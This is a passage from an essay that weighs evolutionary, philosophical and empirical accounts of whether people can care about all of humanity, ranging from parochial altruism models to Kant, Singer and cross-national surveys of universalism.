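The order is the same as Hume's. The rule describes which genes spread over many generations, not how people decide whether to help a cousin, so r should not be read as the altruism weight α. Parents whose love evolved because it helped copies of their genes survive may still love their children for their own sake, so the rule does not support the egoists.

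It also cannot account for kindness to people who are not relatives, which biologists usually explain by reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, I help you and you later help me. If I lose 3 units by helping and would gain 10 from the returned favour, I come out ahead on average as long as the chance of getting it back is above 30 per cent. The chance is often that high between people who live side by side for years, but not between travellers who meet once. In indirect reciprocity, I help you, others see or hear of it, and one of them helps me. The same arithmetic applies, but to the chance that my good reputation brings me help from somebody else.

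Reciprocity is less narrow than kinship because reputation can extend kindness to complete strangers. But reciprocity does not explain why selection would favour helping people who can never repay, when nobody who might reward the helper will find out. Concern for humanity would have to cover many such people, including everyone not yet born.

### A simulation of altruism and war

Kinship and reciprocity explain why people would favour some others, but not why they would be hostile to the rest. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed that generosity within the group and hostility toward outsiders evolved together because each made the other advantageous. They called this combination parochial altruism and tested the idea with a computer simulation of 20 groups, each with 26 members per generation.

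Everyone in the simulation inherits being either an altruist or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or parochial, meaning hostile to them. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which the group shares equally. The altruist's share is less than 0.001, so within a group altruists do worse than those who contribute nothing. Parochial people also do worse than tolerant people, because they miss the gains from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Only parochial altruists fight, since everyone else is either friendly to outsiders or unwilling to risk their lives.

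In each generation the groups meet in pairs. A meeting is more likely to turn hostile the more parochial people there are on either side. If four-fifths of each group are tolerant, the chance of hostility is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Evenly matched groups avoid battle, so a hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides and ends in either a draw or a win for the stronger side. If the stronger side wins, some of the surviving losers also die, with more deaths the more lopsided the contest, and the winners' children take the vacant places. The survivors then share the benefits that altruists create and have children in proportion to what they receive. A quarter of the new generation move to other groups, and one child in 200 gets its traits at random.

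The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, only 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists, most were tolerant but not altruistic, and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism could become established without the other. Altruism could spread only through wars in which groups with many altruists replaced groups with few, and there were no wars without parochial people.

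The peaceful condition is almost as discouraging as the warlike one for anyone who hopes that people care about humanity. Its people get along with outsiders because they benefit from it, and they make no sacrifices even for their neighbours. Tolerant altruists, who would be generous to everyone, remain rare in both conditions.

### How warlike were our ancestors?

The simulation matters for human history only if war killed enough people in prehistory to drive the process. In its warlike condition, 3.6 per cent of the population die in war each generation. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) collected evidence from 15 archaeological entries and eight populations that ethnographers or historians had described. On average, war accounted for about 14 per cent of deaths.

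He then worked out how much an altruistic trait could reduce a person's expected reproduction and still spread, using a condition he calls an analogue of Hamilton's rule. Genetic difference between groups takes the place of relatedness, because a group's victory helps an altruistic gene only if winners carry it more often than losers. Among the Murngin of northern Australia, where war caused 21 per cent of deaths, the trait could lower expected reproduction by about 13 per cent. Among the nearby Anbara, where war caused under 5 per cent, the limit was about 3 per cent. Without competition between groups, even that reduction would cut the share of altruists from 90 per cent to 10 per cent in 150 generations.

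These results depend on a figure for how much altruists improve their group's chance of winning, which Bowles says nobody can estimate for hunter-gatherers. He also grants that researchers disagree about how common prehistoric war was. Burials may not represent the population, archaeologists may prefer to publish signs of violence, and researchers often cannot tell from a skeleton whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own. Other errors make war look rarer than it was, since many fatal arrows never touch bone. Ten of the 15 archaeological entries are also less than 8,500 years old, whereas the unstable climate that Choi and Bowles think made war frequent ended about 10,000 years ago. The older evidence varies widely, with war accounting for 46 per cent of deaths at one Nubian site and 3 per cent at another nearby.

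Even if the average were several times too high, there would still be about as many war deaths as the simulation requires. It would be more damaging if many of these people died in quarrels within their own group, or in raids whose outcome had little to do with how many altruists each side had, because such deaths would not favour parochial altruists. Choi and Bowles claim only that the two traits could have evolved together, and they say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist.

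### From origin to limit

Even if concern for others evolved through kinship, reciprocity and war, concern for anyone beyond relatives, partners and one's own group need not be pretence or error. Natural selection produces dispositions that respond to cues, and a cue can occur where the original benefit is absent. Reed warblers evolved to feed the gaping mouths in their nests because those mouths usually belonged to their own chicks, but they will also feed a cuckoo. Adoptive parents love children who are not related to them. Hume remarked that we also sympathise with animals, though neither kinship nor reciprocity would favour pity for an injured bird.

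A defender of the partial view can reply that selection also trims such mistakes. Some birds that cuckoos often exploit have learned, over evolutionary time, to throw out strange eggs. But this happens only when the mistakes are common and costly. Our ancestors had no chance to waste food on people thousands of miles away, so selection had no occasion to produce a specific barrier against caring about them. (Nor did it have any occasion to produce a specific desire to help them.)

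An argument from the origin of concern to its present limit would need to show that the disposition itself responds to group membership, and doesn't merely begin with whoever is nearby. Hamilton's rule and reciprocity cannot show this, because they explain why helping certain people would spread, but not how precisely the resulting feelings pick those people out. Parochial altruism is a better candidate, because it holds that selection favours hostility to outsiders as well. The argument would then need evidence that living people have this disposition, that a photograph or a common enemy cannot make them see an outsider as one of their own, and that no other motive, such as the conscience Smith described, compensates for the missing concern. Finally, the limit would have to withstand upbringing, but Choi and Bowles write that there is "ample evidence" that teaching and other socialization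 can redirect or even override human parochialism.

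## The view that concern for everyone comes from reasoning and institutions

If teaching can override parochialism, as Choi and Bowles allow, our natural feelings need not decide whom we care about. Some philosophers accept most of what Hume wrote about partial feeling but still think people can have impartial concern. They think people reach it by argument, and that laws, schools and peace help to sustain it. If they are right, concern should tend to widen as children learn to reason and as societies build institutions that treat everyone alike, but people should also be able to lose it.

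### Mozi's caretaker

Mozi, whose followers Mencius attacked, taught in China in the fifth century BCE. His school was the first in China to search explicitly for objective moral standards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* (2002). The Mohists concluded that the correct standards are those that maximise the community's well-being, and that putting one's own family first does not do this (Schneider, *The Ethics of Mozi*, 2022).

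Mozi's best-known argument for impartial care is about whom people would trust with their own family. A man is leaving for war, or on a mission to a distant state, and does not know whether he will return. He must leave his parents, wife and children in someone's care. One candidate looks after his friends' families as he does his own. The other thinks this is impossible and puts his own family first. Mozi says that in such a case "there are no fools in all the world", in Philip J. Ivanhoe's translation on the page for the podcast *Episode 27 of This Is the Way*. He argues that even people who reject impartiality would choose the impartial caretaker, which contradicts what they say.

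This shows that people want others to be impartial, but not that they have a reason to be impartial themselves. The traveller chooses the impartial caretaker because he is partial to his own family, and he would prefer one who was partial to them too. Mozi also offers him only two extremes. In the earlier table, A favours family but would go to some trouble for a stranger's children, while B is impartial but would hardly bother. A would usually be the better caretaker. The traveller's children would do better with B only if there was too little food for both families.

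The argument works better for public officials than for private people. Someone who may one day need a judge or a famine relief officer has good reason to want one who does not favour his own relatives, and can want this without loving strangers. In the same chapter, Mozi argues that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, and that the surest way to achieve this is to treat their parents well first. This appeal to reciprocity gives the son little reason to care about people who could never return the favour.

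Mozi also praised devotion to parents, which seems to conflict with caring for everyone's parents alike. According to the blog post *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, one difficulty is that being a good son depends on more than how much one benefits or harms one's father, so caring for everyone would not be enough to make someone a good son.

### Kant on love as a duty

Immanuel Kant thought that beneficence toward everyone was a duty that did not depend on feeling. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers the biblical command to love one's neighbour, and even one's enemy. Because nobody can feel affection on command, he takes this to require what he calls practical love, which means doing good to people because it is right, whether or not one likes them. He imagines a philanthropist whose grief has ended all his sympathy for others, but who makes himself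 help them anyway.

Kant gives a reason for the duty to help others in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Everyone in need wants help. If a man makes it his principle never to help others, and everyone adopts the same principle, they will refuse him when he needs help. He therefore cannot consistently want everyone to live by it. This argument applies to all human beings, but it does not require the same help for each. Kant says we can wish everyone well equally and still do much more for those close to us. He also admits that goodwill toward all humanity reaches the most people but is the weakest kind.

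In practice, a follower of Kant might rank people much as Mencius did, with relatives first and strangers well behind. But the stranger's claim would not have to come from family affection, and it would still hold when the helper felt nothing. Kant's argument is weakest against someone who expects never to need help, or would rather go without it than give it. Kant could answer that human beings are never that independent. That is true of nearly everyone, but a very powerful person has less to fear from a world in which nobody helps anybody.

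### Singer's escalator

Singer thinks that evolution gave our ancestors the partial altruism that Hamilton's rule predicts, and that reasoning then extended it. In a tribal quarrel over food, a man who defends his share by saying "it is good for me" will persuade nobody. He has to give reasons that the others could accept, and from their point of view his interests matter no more than anyone else's. Once people are used to justifying themselves to their tribe, they can ask why the same reasons should stop at its edge, since the tribe is only one group among many, just as each member is only one person among many. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may carry people further than they intended. He thought that the circle had already widened "from family and tribe to nation and race", and that people were beginning to recognise obligations to all human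 beings.

An egoist can refuse to begin the reasoning that leads to concern for everyone, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick explained in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from everyone's point of view, he can hardly deny that other people's happiness is good too. But if he says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, he hasn't committed himself to caring about theirs. To get his neighbours' cooperation, he can still offer them reasons that appeal to them without accepting those reasons himself.

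A nationalist can follow Singer's argument further and still reject its conclusion. Suppose she sincerely justifies her conduct to her fellow citizens, and tells any foreigner who asks that everyone should put their own country first. She is consistent, because she allows foreigners to do the same. Her principle applies to everyone, which seems to be all that giving reasons requires, but it doesn't give everyone's interests equal weight. To reach equal weight, Singer needs the further premise that a person's birthplace doesn't affect how much their interests count. Many people find this obvious, but the nationalist denies it.

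People also use reasoning to narrow their concern. Graham and colleagues object that Singer attributes concern for family and tribe to instinct and wider concern to reason, when people argue for both. Some argue that we owe more to those close to us. Others argue that foreign aid is inefficient or harmful, or that people find caring for those nearby more satisfying and so are more likely to keep it up. The British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* describes terrorists as one product of moral thinking that promotes care for some people and aggression toward others. Singer might reply that these are bad arguments, but his account of history depends on people being persuaded by good ones, and a sound argument will not necessarily persuade them.

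### The case against empathy

If concern for everyone comes from reasoning, feeling may get in its way. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues this in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means sharing another person's feelings. He compares it to a spotlight because we direct it at a few people, those who are near, attractive or like ourselves, and overlook everyone else. Bloom thinks we would do better with compassion and with reasoning about how to help others.

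The philosopher Jesse Prinz had already criticised empathy in a 2011 article, also called "Against Empathy". He argues that people can judge an act wrong and be moved to oppose it without sharing any victim's feelings, as when they condemn tax evasion, which has no particular victim. Like Bloom, he thinks that empathy favours people who resemble us. But he thinks that moral judgment rests on emotions, and that other emotions, such as anger and guilt, are better than empathy at moving people to act, so he does not want to replace empathy with reasoning. Of the two, only Bloom's argument supports the view that impartial concern comes from reasoning.

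Both could point to an experiment that Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, reported. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was waiting for a drug that would make her remaining years much more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how she felt. They then offered everyone the chance to move Sheri from the waiting list into a group that would get help at once, and explained that this would put her ahead of children who were in greater need, had less time to live or had waited longer. About a third of those who had listened objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. (Sheri and the waiting list were fictional, but the participants did not know this.)

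In the paper's other experiment, participants assigned tasks to two workers, and feeling for one worker made them more likely to give that worker the better task. Those who did so agreed with the other participants that favouring one worker was less fair and less moral, so they evidently knew what fairness required when they acted against it.

This is good evidence for Bloom's complaint, but it is also a problem for his remedy, because Batson uses "empathy" to mean something close to the compassion that Bloom recommends. Someone who doesn't share Sheri's fear at all can still want her to fare better and move her ahead of a sicker child. Compassion would need to extend to the other children on the list too, but the participants had never heard them speak.

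Concern for one person can also spread to others. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) found that people who had come to feel for a young woman with AIDS had more positive attitudes toward people with AIDS in general. They found the same with a homeless man and homeless people in general. These studies measured attitudes toward a group, and participants had no scarce medicine to share out. Feeling for one member of a group may help the rest when people do not have to choose between them, but it may harm the rest when they do, as with the waiting list.

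### Whether reasoning can move anyone

The main objection to leaving out feeling comes from Hume, who argued that reason alone cannot motivate us. On his view, reasoning can tell us which of two charities will save more lives, but it cannot make us want to save any. In the *Treatise* he writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to "the scratching of my finger". If Hume is right, Singer's escalator of reason works only on people who already want to be able to justify themselves to others, and someone without that wish could follow every step of the argument and still do nothing.

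Kant disagreed, because he thought reason produces its own motive, which he called respect for the moral law. But even he did not rely on it entirely. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says we should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons, because the painful sympathy we feel there helps us do what the thought of duty alone might not achieve.

The experimental evidence on whether feeling moves people to give is less clear than Hume's reply suggests. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports a test with a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide real money with another, who has no say. The researchers expected a common perspective-taking exercise to make people more generous, but it did not. However, Sheri and Elaine were both in trouble, while the recipient in a dictator game need not be.

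Another approach is to study people who already make large sacrifices for strangers. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 similar people from the general population. On average, the effective altruists said they gave away 15.5 per cent of their income and the organ donors 10.5 per cent, both significantly more than the general-population group. The effective altruists were generally better at reasoning, and the organ donors had more empathic ability.

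In one task, participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, either socially close or distant. The organ donors were more generous than the effective altruists, and both were more generous than the comparison group. Across the study's measures, empathy and reasoning independently predicted more impartial and more effective giving, and people with a lot of both were often the most willing to help.

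These are correlations, so they cannot show that either ability makes people generous. They do count against the idea that empathy generally prevents impartial concern, because if it did, the organ donors should have been unusually partial. Bloom could reply that empathy is harmless in people already committed to helping strangers. Hume could reply that some feeling must make the effective altruists want to use their reasoning this way. Law and colleagues' figures are consistent with both replies.

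### Whether concern widens in childhood

If reasoning widens concern, older children should care about more people than younger ones do. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought something like this, arguing that children gradually become able to see that every human being has value, whatever the conventions of their society. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that in some respects the opposite happens. They focus on judgments about who has an obligation to help, and compare children aged five to seven with those aged eight to ten and with adults.

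Marshall and other researchers told stories to five- to ten-year-olds in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda. In each story, a child had fallen over or was hungry, and the person nearby was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. The researchers asked the children whether this person had to help. In all five countries, the younger children thought everyone did, including the stranger. Older German and American children thought only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought friends and strangers had to help too, and older children in Uganda were even more likely to think so than younger ones.

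Two American studies found a similar pattern for physical distance. Younger children were more likely than older children and adults to think that a bystander had to help an adult in need, whether the two were close together or far apart. The younger children mentioned how serious the situation was, for example that the person might have a broken leg. Older children more often said that nobody had to help, because "everyone gets to choose what they want to do".

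That answer is moral reasoning. The older children had learned a principle about individual freedom, which Marshall and colleagues suggest they picked up from an individualist culture, and applying it to the stranger led them to a narrower conclusion. So children who get better at reasoning do not necessarily recognise more obligations. The children in Uganda presumably also got better at reasoning as they grew, but they moved the other way. Culture seems to matter more here than the ability to reason.

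It is less clear that the older American children cared less about strangers. When the researchers described one person who had helped a friend and another who had helped a stranger, younger American children thought them equally nice, while older ones thought the one who had helped the stranger was nicer. The older children still seem to have thought helping strangers was good, but not compulsory. Adults who give to charity often see their giving the same way.

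Some evidence on what children do with their own things goes against Marshall and colleagues' argument. They acknowledge that older children are more likely to give stickers they value to strangers, and more willing to give up their own resources to correct an unfair division. Other studies find that children favour those close to them more as they get older, and Marshall and colleagues think the evidence on behaviour is too unclear for a firm conclusion. In the studies of distance and of parents, friends and strangers, helping one person did not mean leaving another without help. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that young children may say everyone must help partly because they do not yet understand what people give up to help.

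The young children's generosity isn't especially directed at humanity either. When researchers asked American five- to nine-year-olds to choose between human and animal lives, the children tended to save two dogs rather than one person. Adults saved one person rather than a hundred dogs. If children start with a wide moral circle, it narrows partly because they learn to put humanity first.

These results give some support to the view that concern for all people is natural, as does the finding that toddlers help unfamiliar adults. But by age five, children have already heard adults tell them for years to be kind to everyone. The results also fit a version of the third view in which institutions and upbringing, rather than reasoning, determine how much of a young child's broad sense of obligation persists.

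### Humanity in law

Historical change is a better test of what institutions can do. *The slow creation of humanity* (McFarland, 2011) traces, from the fifteenth century to the present, the idea that all human beings form a single family. It follows the idea through the end of slavery, the creation of "crimes against humanity" as a legal category and the growth of human rights, focusing on five people. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Spanish friar, defended the peoples of the Americas against their conquerors, and Granville Sharp fought slavery in the English courts. Edmund Dene Morel exposed the forced labour in Leopold II's Congo. H. G. Wells campaigned for a declaration of human rights during the Second World War, and Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the United Nations commission that drafted one.

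McFarland calls this process incomplete, and it was incomplete even in some of his heroes. Las Casas for a time recommended bringing enslaved Africans to the Americas to spare the Indigenous people, and later bitterly regretted it. In 1920 Morel, who had done so much for the Congolese, published a lurid pamphlet against the presence of African troops in the German Rhineland. Both men had come to care about particular people whose suffering they knew well, but their concern did not automatically extend to everyone else.

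The growth of these laws is also uncertain evidence about what most people feel. A small, determined movement can win a law that the majority hardly thinks about. Like Hume's rules of property, the law then protects people even from those who do not care about them. A country could therefore treat foreigners better over a century without its citizens coming to care more about them.

But institutions can also teach people to care. Graham and colleagues quote a nineteenth-century Massachusetts law that told teachers to instil "love of country, humanity and universal benevolence", and a similar law in Maine that added kindness to birds and animals. Neither legislature saw any conflict between loving one's country and loving humanity. The ancient Spartans, by contrast, taught that despising outsiders was a virtue. Schools can evidently teach either attitude, depending on who runs them.

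In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain when people become more inclusive. They accept that evolution made our ancestors hostile to outsiders in some circumstances, but deny that it made this hostility fixed. They think people restrict their concern to their own group when outsiders seem to bring violence or disease, or to compete for scarce food. When a society is safe, healthy and reasonably prosperous, its members can include others. Some water fleas have a comparable flexibility, and grow protective spines only when they detect chemicals from predators in the water.

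On this account, moral progress can reverse. War, epidemics or economic collapse could make people hostile to outsiders again, and so could a politician who falsely convinces them that they are in danger. Nazi propaganda described Jews as vermin and carriers of disease, which is the kind of signal Buchanan and Powell have in mind. Some evidence fits their theory. Marshall and colleagues cite research in which adults who trust others less tend to have a narrower moral circle, and Cappelen and colleagues find a link between democracy and universalism.

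The theory is hard to test because an imagined threat can count as much as a real one. If a rich and well-educated society turns on its minorities, Buchanan and Powell can always say that its people must have felt threatened. Researchers would need to measure how threatened people felt before they changed their behaviour. Safety also does not seem to be enough by itself. The Russian nobles in Herd's example were rich and mostly secure, and did little for their serfs. This is consistent with the theory, which makes safety a condition for inclusive morality rather than a guarantee of it. We therefore cannot infer how people will treat outsiders just from knowing that they are comfortable, or assume that those who are generous to outsiders in good times will remain so in bad ones.

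### Tokens for the world

Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues (2009), in *Globalization and human cooperation*, tested whether contact with distant people widens concern or makes people defend their own group more fiercely. They recruited adults in six countries, in and around cities such as Columbus in the United States, Milan in Italy and Kazan in Russia. Each participant received ten tokens, worth the local equivalent of 50 US cents apiece, and divided them among three envelopes.

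Participants kept any tokens they put in the Personal envelope. The researchers doubled the tokens in the Local envelope and split them equally among four people from the same area, including the participant. They tripled the tokens in the World envelope and split them equally among twelve people: the same four and two groups of four from unnamed other countries. The participant therefore got back one token for each one kept, half a token for each one put in Local and a quarter for each one put in World. A purely selfish person would keep all 10 tokens, but if all twelve people put everything into World, each would end up with 30.

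Buchan and colleagues report the average contributions of 1,027 people. The table below shows these averages, the number of tokens kept, and an index of how globalised each country was. A higher index means more trade, travel, communication and political ties with other countries.

| Country | Globalisation index | Tokens to World | Tokens to Local | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.87 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
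| Italy | 0.67 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Russia | 0.60 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Argentina | 0.38 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| South Africa | 0.34 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Iran | 0.20 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

People in more globalised countries gave more to World, with only Italy and Russia out of order in the ranking. Even in Iran, people put more into World than into Local. Within countries, people who had more contact with the rest of the world, for example through travel, foreign news or working for a multinational company, also gave more to World. The difference was modest. A person whose contact score was 10 per cent higher was about 5 per cent more likely to put in all ten tokens. How much people gave in an earlier round, when they could give only to local people, predicted this much better. Someone who had given 10 per cent more in that round was about 22 per cent more likely to put in all ten.

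A large contribution to World does not show that someone is impartial. A participant who gives local people an altruism weight of 0.4 and foreigners 0.3 would value a token at 1 if kept, 1.1 in the Local envelope (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.4) and 1.15 in the World envelope (0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.25 × 0.3). This participant would put everything into World despite favouring local people, because tokens there produce more in total. If the weight on foreigners fell to 0.2, a World token would be worth only 0.95 and everything would go to Local. The choice also involved only five dollars.

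*Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2018) is a later analysis of the same experiment that looks at how attached participants felt to their community, their country and the world as a whole. In every country, attachment to the world was the weakest of the three on average, though in the United States it was not far behind attachment to the local community. People with more international contact felt more attached to the world, and this partly accounted for their larger contributions to it. They did not give less to Local as a result, which is some evidence against the view that concern for humanity must come at the expense of neighbours.

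None of this establishes that globalisation causes people to care more. People who already like foreigners and are curious about them may travel more and read more foreign news. The experiment covered only six countries, and mostly one region in each, so the order in the table could also reflect other differences between the places. Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation*, a commentary on the experiment, is subtitled "Some minuscule evidence".

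Cooperation also depends on the rewards. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* describes a later online experiment in which 1,401 people played a similar game over repeated rounds. When players could cooperate locally, they cooperated less at the global level, but larger rewards for global cooperation made up for this loss. Players' sense of which group they belonged to affected how much they cooperated, and cooperating also changed that sense. An institution that rewards working with foreigners may therefore get people to cooperate with them before feeling any attachment to them, and some of the attachment may come afterward.

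## How evenly people in sixty countries weigh strangers

Six countries are too few to tell whether concern for strangers varies with a country's wealth, religion or form of government. Cappelen and colleagues studied sixty by adding questions to the 2020 Gallup World Poll, which interviews people aged 15 and over. They called the result the Global Universalism Survey. They define universalism as giving strangers the same weight as members of one's own groups.

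Gallup's interviewers got usable answers from 63,788 people, in countries that account for 85 per cent of the world's population. They reached most respondents by dialling random phone numbers, and visited homes only in India and Pakistan. Gallup then weighted the answers so that each national sample matched the country's population by age and gender and, where reliable figures existed, by education or social position.

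Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000 and had to give it all away to two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's own country. Depending on the version of the question, the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of the five versions, chosen at random. Everyone then divided another $1,000 between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world.

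*Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes in detail how the sum varied with national income. Indians divided 9,000 rupees and Zimbabweans 50 US dollars. After each answer, the interviewer read both amounts back and asked whether they were right.

### What a split reveals

Cappelen and colleagues work out relative altruism weights from these splits by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of the money someone receives, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If s is the stranger's share, the respondent chooses s to make this total as large as possible:

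α(in-group) · ln(1 − s) + α(stranger) · ln(s)

At the best split, moving one more dollar from one person to the other gains nothing. An extra dollar is worth α(in-group)/(1 − s) if it goes to the in-group member and α(stranger)/s if it goes to the stranger. Setting the two equal gives

α(stranger) / α(in-group) = s / (1 − s)

Someone who gives the stranger 26 per cent therefore values the stranger's welfare about 0.35 times as much as the in-group member's (0.26/0.74). For someone who gives 46 per cent, the figure is about 0.85 (0.46/0.54).

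| Stranger's share | Stranger's relative weight | Where this share occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 or less | 15% of all decisions |
| 20% | 0.25 | The most that 17% of respondents gave across their answers |
| 26% | 0.35 | Average in China, India and Israel |
| 37% | 0.59 | Average of the whole sample |
| 46% | 0.85 | Average in Ethiopia |
| 50% | 1 | Half of all decisions, and every decision by about 26% of respondents |

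The split depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Of the three people in the earlier example, A (0.8 for family, 0.4 for strangers) would give the stranger a third of the money, B (0.1 for everyone) would give half, and C, who wishes strangers ill, would give nothing. Only B would count as a universalist, although A cares more about strangers than B does. Someone who cared about neither recipient would have no reason to prefer any split, but might answer "half each" just to move on, and would then count as a universalist too.

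Even the ratios depend on the assumption that the gift is all the money either recipient has. If a respondent instead pictures two people who already have $10,000 each, giving $260 to the stranger and $740 to the relative implies weighing the stranger 0.96 times as heavily as the relative (10,260/10,740). Anyone who weighed the stranger less than about 0.91 times as heavily would give the relative the whole $1,000, because even that would make the relative only slightly richer. So the 15 per cent of decisions that left the stranger with nothing do not show that those respondents were indifferent to strangers. The ratios are more useful for comparing people than as literal measures of what a stranger is worth to them, though an equal split implies equal weights on either assumption.

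### Relatives, compatriots and foreigners

People were least even-handed when the other recipient was a relative. This was true in 55 of the 60 countries, and in 42 of them friends came second. On average, respondents gave relatives about 22 per cent more than they gave people who merely shared their religion.

More surprisingly, people also clearly favoured an anonymous compatriot over a person from anywhere in the world. Across countries, the more distant person's share averaged 37.5 per cent in this comparison and 38.1 per cent in the domestic ones. Someone who split at both averages would value an anonymous compatriot at 0.62 times a member of their own group, and a person from anywhere at 0.60 times that compatriot, or 0.37 times the group member. Cappelen and colleagues average the domestic and foreign shares into one composite score, which does not show this larger combined drop.

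The composite averages in the table range from 26 per cent to 46 per cent, and Zambia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Brazil come just below Ethiopia. A low average need not mean that most people in a country are moderately partial. If half of them split equally and the other half gave strangers nothing, the average would be 25 per cent, close to China's. Differences between countries account for only 8.4 per cent of the variation between respondents. Some of the rest is error, but people from the same country can evidently differ a great deal.

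The ranking also depends on whom the interviewers reached. According to the 2022 version, 61 per cent of respondents in Ethiopia lived in a large city and 34 per cent had completed college. In India, where interviewers went to people's homes, the figures were 12 and 9 per cent. Weighting can correct for some of this, but it cannot supply the views of people without telephones. In Vietnam, nearly half the respondents left at least one of the money questions unanswered.

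The survey does not support some psychologists' view that people in rich Western countries are unusually universalist. Richer countries had slightly lower composite scores (a correlation of −0.24, which could be due to chance). The link came entirely from the domestic comparisons, where the correlation was −0.43, compared with −0.01 for comparisons between compatriots and foreigners. Western Europeans were relatively even-handed toward foreigners, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East did better in the domestic comparisons.

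Within countries, older people, men and religious people gave strangers slightly less, usually by one or two percentage points. The results for education bear more on the view that concern for everyone comes from reasoning. In rich Western countries, graduates gave strangers a little more than non-graduates did, but in low- and middle-income countries they gave a little less. Education may teach different things in different places, or different kinds of people may go to college. Researchers who had studied only Westerners could easily have concluded that education makes people more universalist.

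### Asked what is right

Cappelen and colleagues tested whether people who favour their own group think they ought to treat everyone equally but fail to do it. They asked a random half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. Respondents who heard the ordinary question gave in-group members 63.4 per cent on average, and those who heard the moral question gave only 0.6 percentage points less. The researchers also told some of those asked the moral question to assume that the two recipients were equally good people, and this made no significant difference.

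So most people who favoured their own group seem to have thought they were right to. The moral opinions were hardly more impartial than the choices, although Hume wrote that the heart does not always take part in our impartial opinions. A wish to be consistent cannot explain the similarity, because different people answered the two versions. It could partly be explained by respondents to the ordinary question giving the interviewer the answer they thought proper. The gap between opinions and choices might also be wider if being impartial meant giving up something of one's own.

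### Kinship, irrigation and democracy

One explanation for the differences between countries is that people learn whatever morality makes cooperation worthwhile. Loyalty to kin was useful where extended families produced and traded together, while farmers who depended on irrigation needed their neighbours to help build and maintain it. Among countries of similar income, Cappelen and colleagues found lower universalism where ancestral kinship ties were tight (a correlation of −0.42), where cousins marry more often (−0.44) and where people's ancestors relied on irrigation (−0.38). Countries with a larger share of Christians were more universalist (0.55), which fits a theory that the medieval Western Church weakened extended families.

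These correlations are weak evidence about causes. Countries with tight kinship differ from others in many ways. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so the sixty countries are not sixty independent tests. Without the adjustment for income, the correlation with kinship weakens to −0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

The evidence about democracy comes from a better design, which compares age groups within countries. Cappelen and colleagues scored each respondent from 0 to 10 for how democratic their country had been on average during their lifetime. If democracy makes people more universalist, the young should be more universalist than the old where democracy came recently, and this pattern should be weaker or reversed where democracy has declined. The comparison removes the influence of anything constant about a country and any effect of age that is the same everywhere.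 Each extra point of lifetime democracy was associated with 0.38 percentage points more for the stranger, or 3.8 points over the whole scale. A separate analysis compared 2,741 migrants who lived in the same country but came from more or less democratic ones, and found a result in the same direction.

Other changes may have accompanied democracy, such as better schools or the end of a war, though average income over the respondent's lifetime did not explain the result. Migrants may also differ from the people who stayed at home. Cappelen and colleagues call the evidence tentative. Even if the effect is real, democracy may mainly lead people to treat fellow citizens alike and do little to make them care about humanity as a whole. The effect was larger in the domestic comparisons than in those between compatriots and foreigners, and among migrants only the domestic effect was statistically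 significant.

### Reversed answers and imaginary money

In 11 per cent of decisions, respondents gave the more distant person more than the closer one. Cappelen and colleagues suspected that many of these answers had the two amounts swapped, either because the respondent was confused or because the interviewer recorded them in the wrong order. They reversed the answers of 4,328 people, 6.8 per cent of the sample, who had given the more distant person at least half in every question and more than half in at least half of the questions.

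They had good reasons. Among respondents who gave their own group at least half, those who gave strangers more were also more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. Among those who gave strangers more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have helped, as one would expect if many had reversed their answers. In the 2022 version, Cappelen and colleagues report that the links with age and gender also change direction, and that the odd answers were concentrated in certain parts of the sample.

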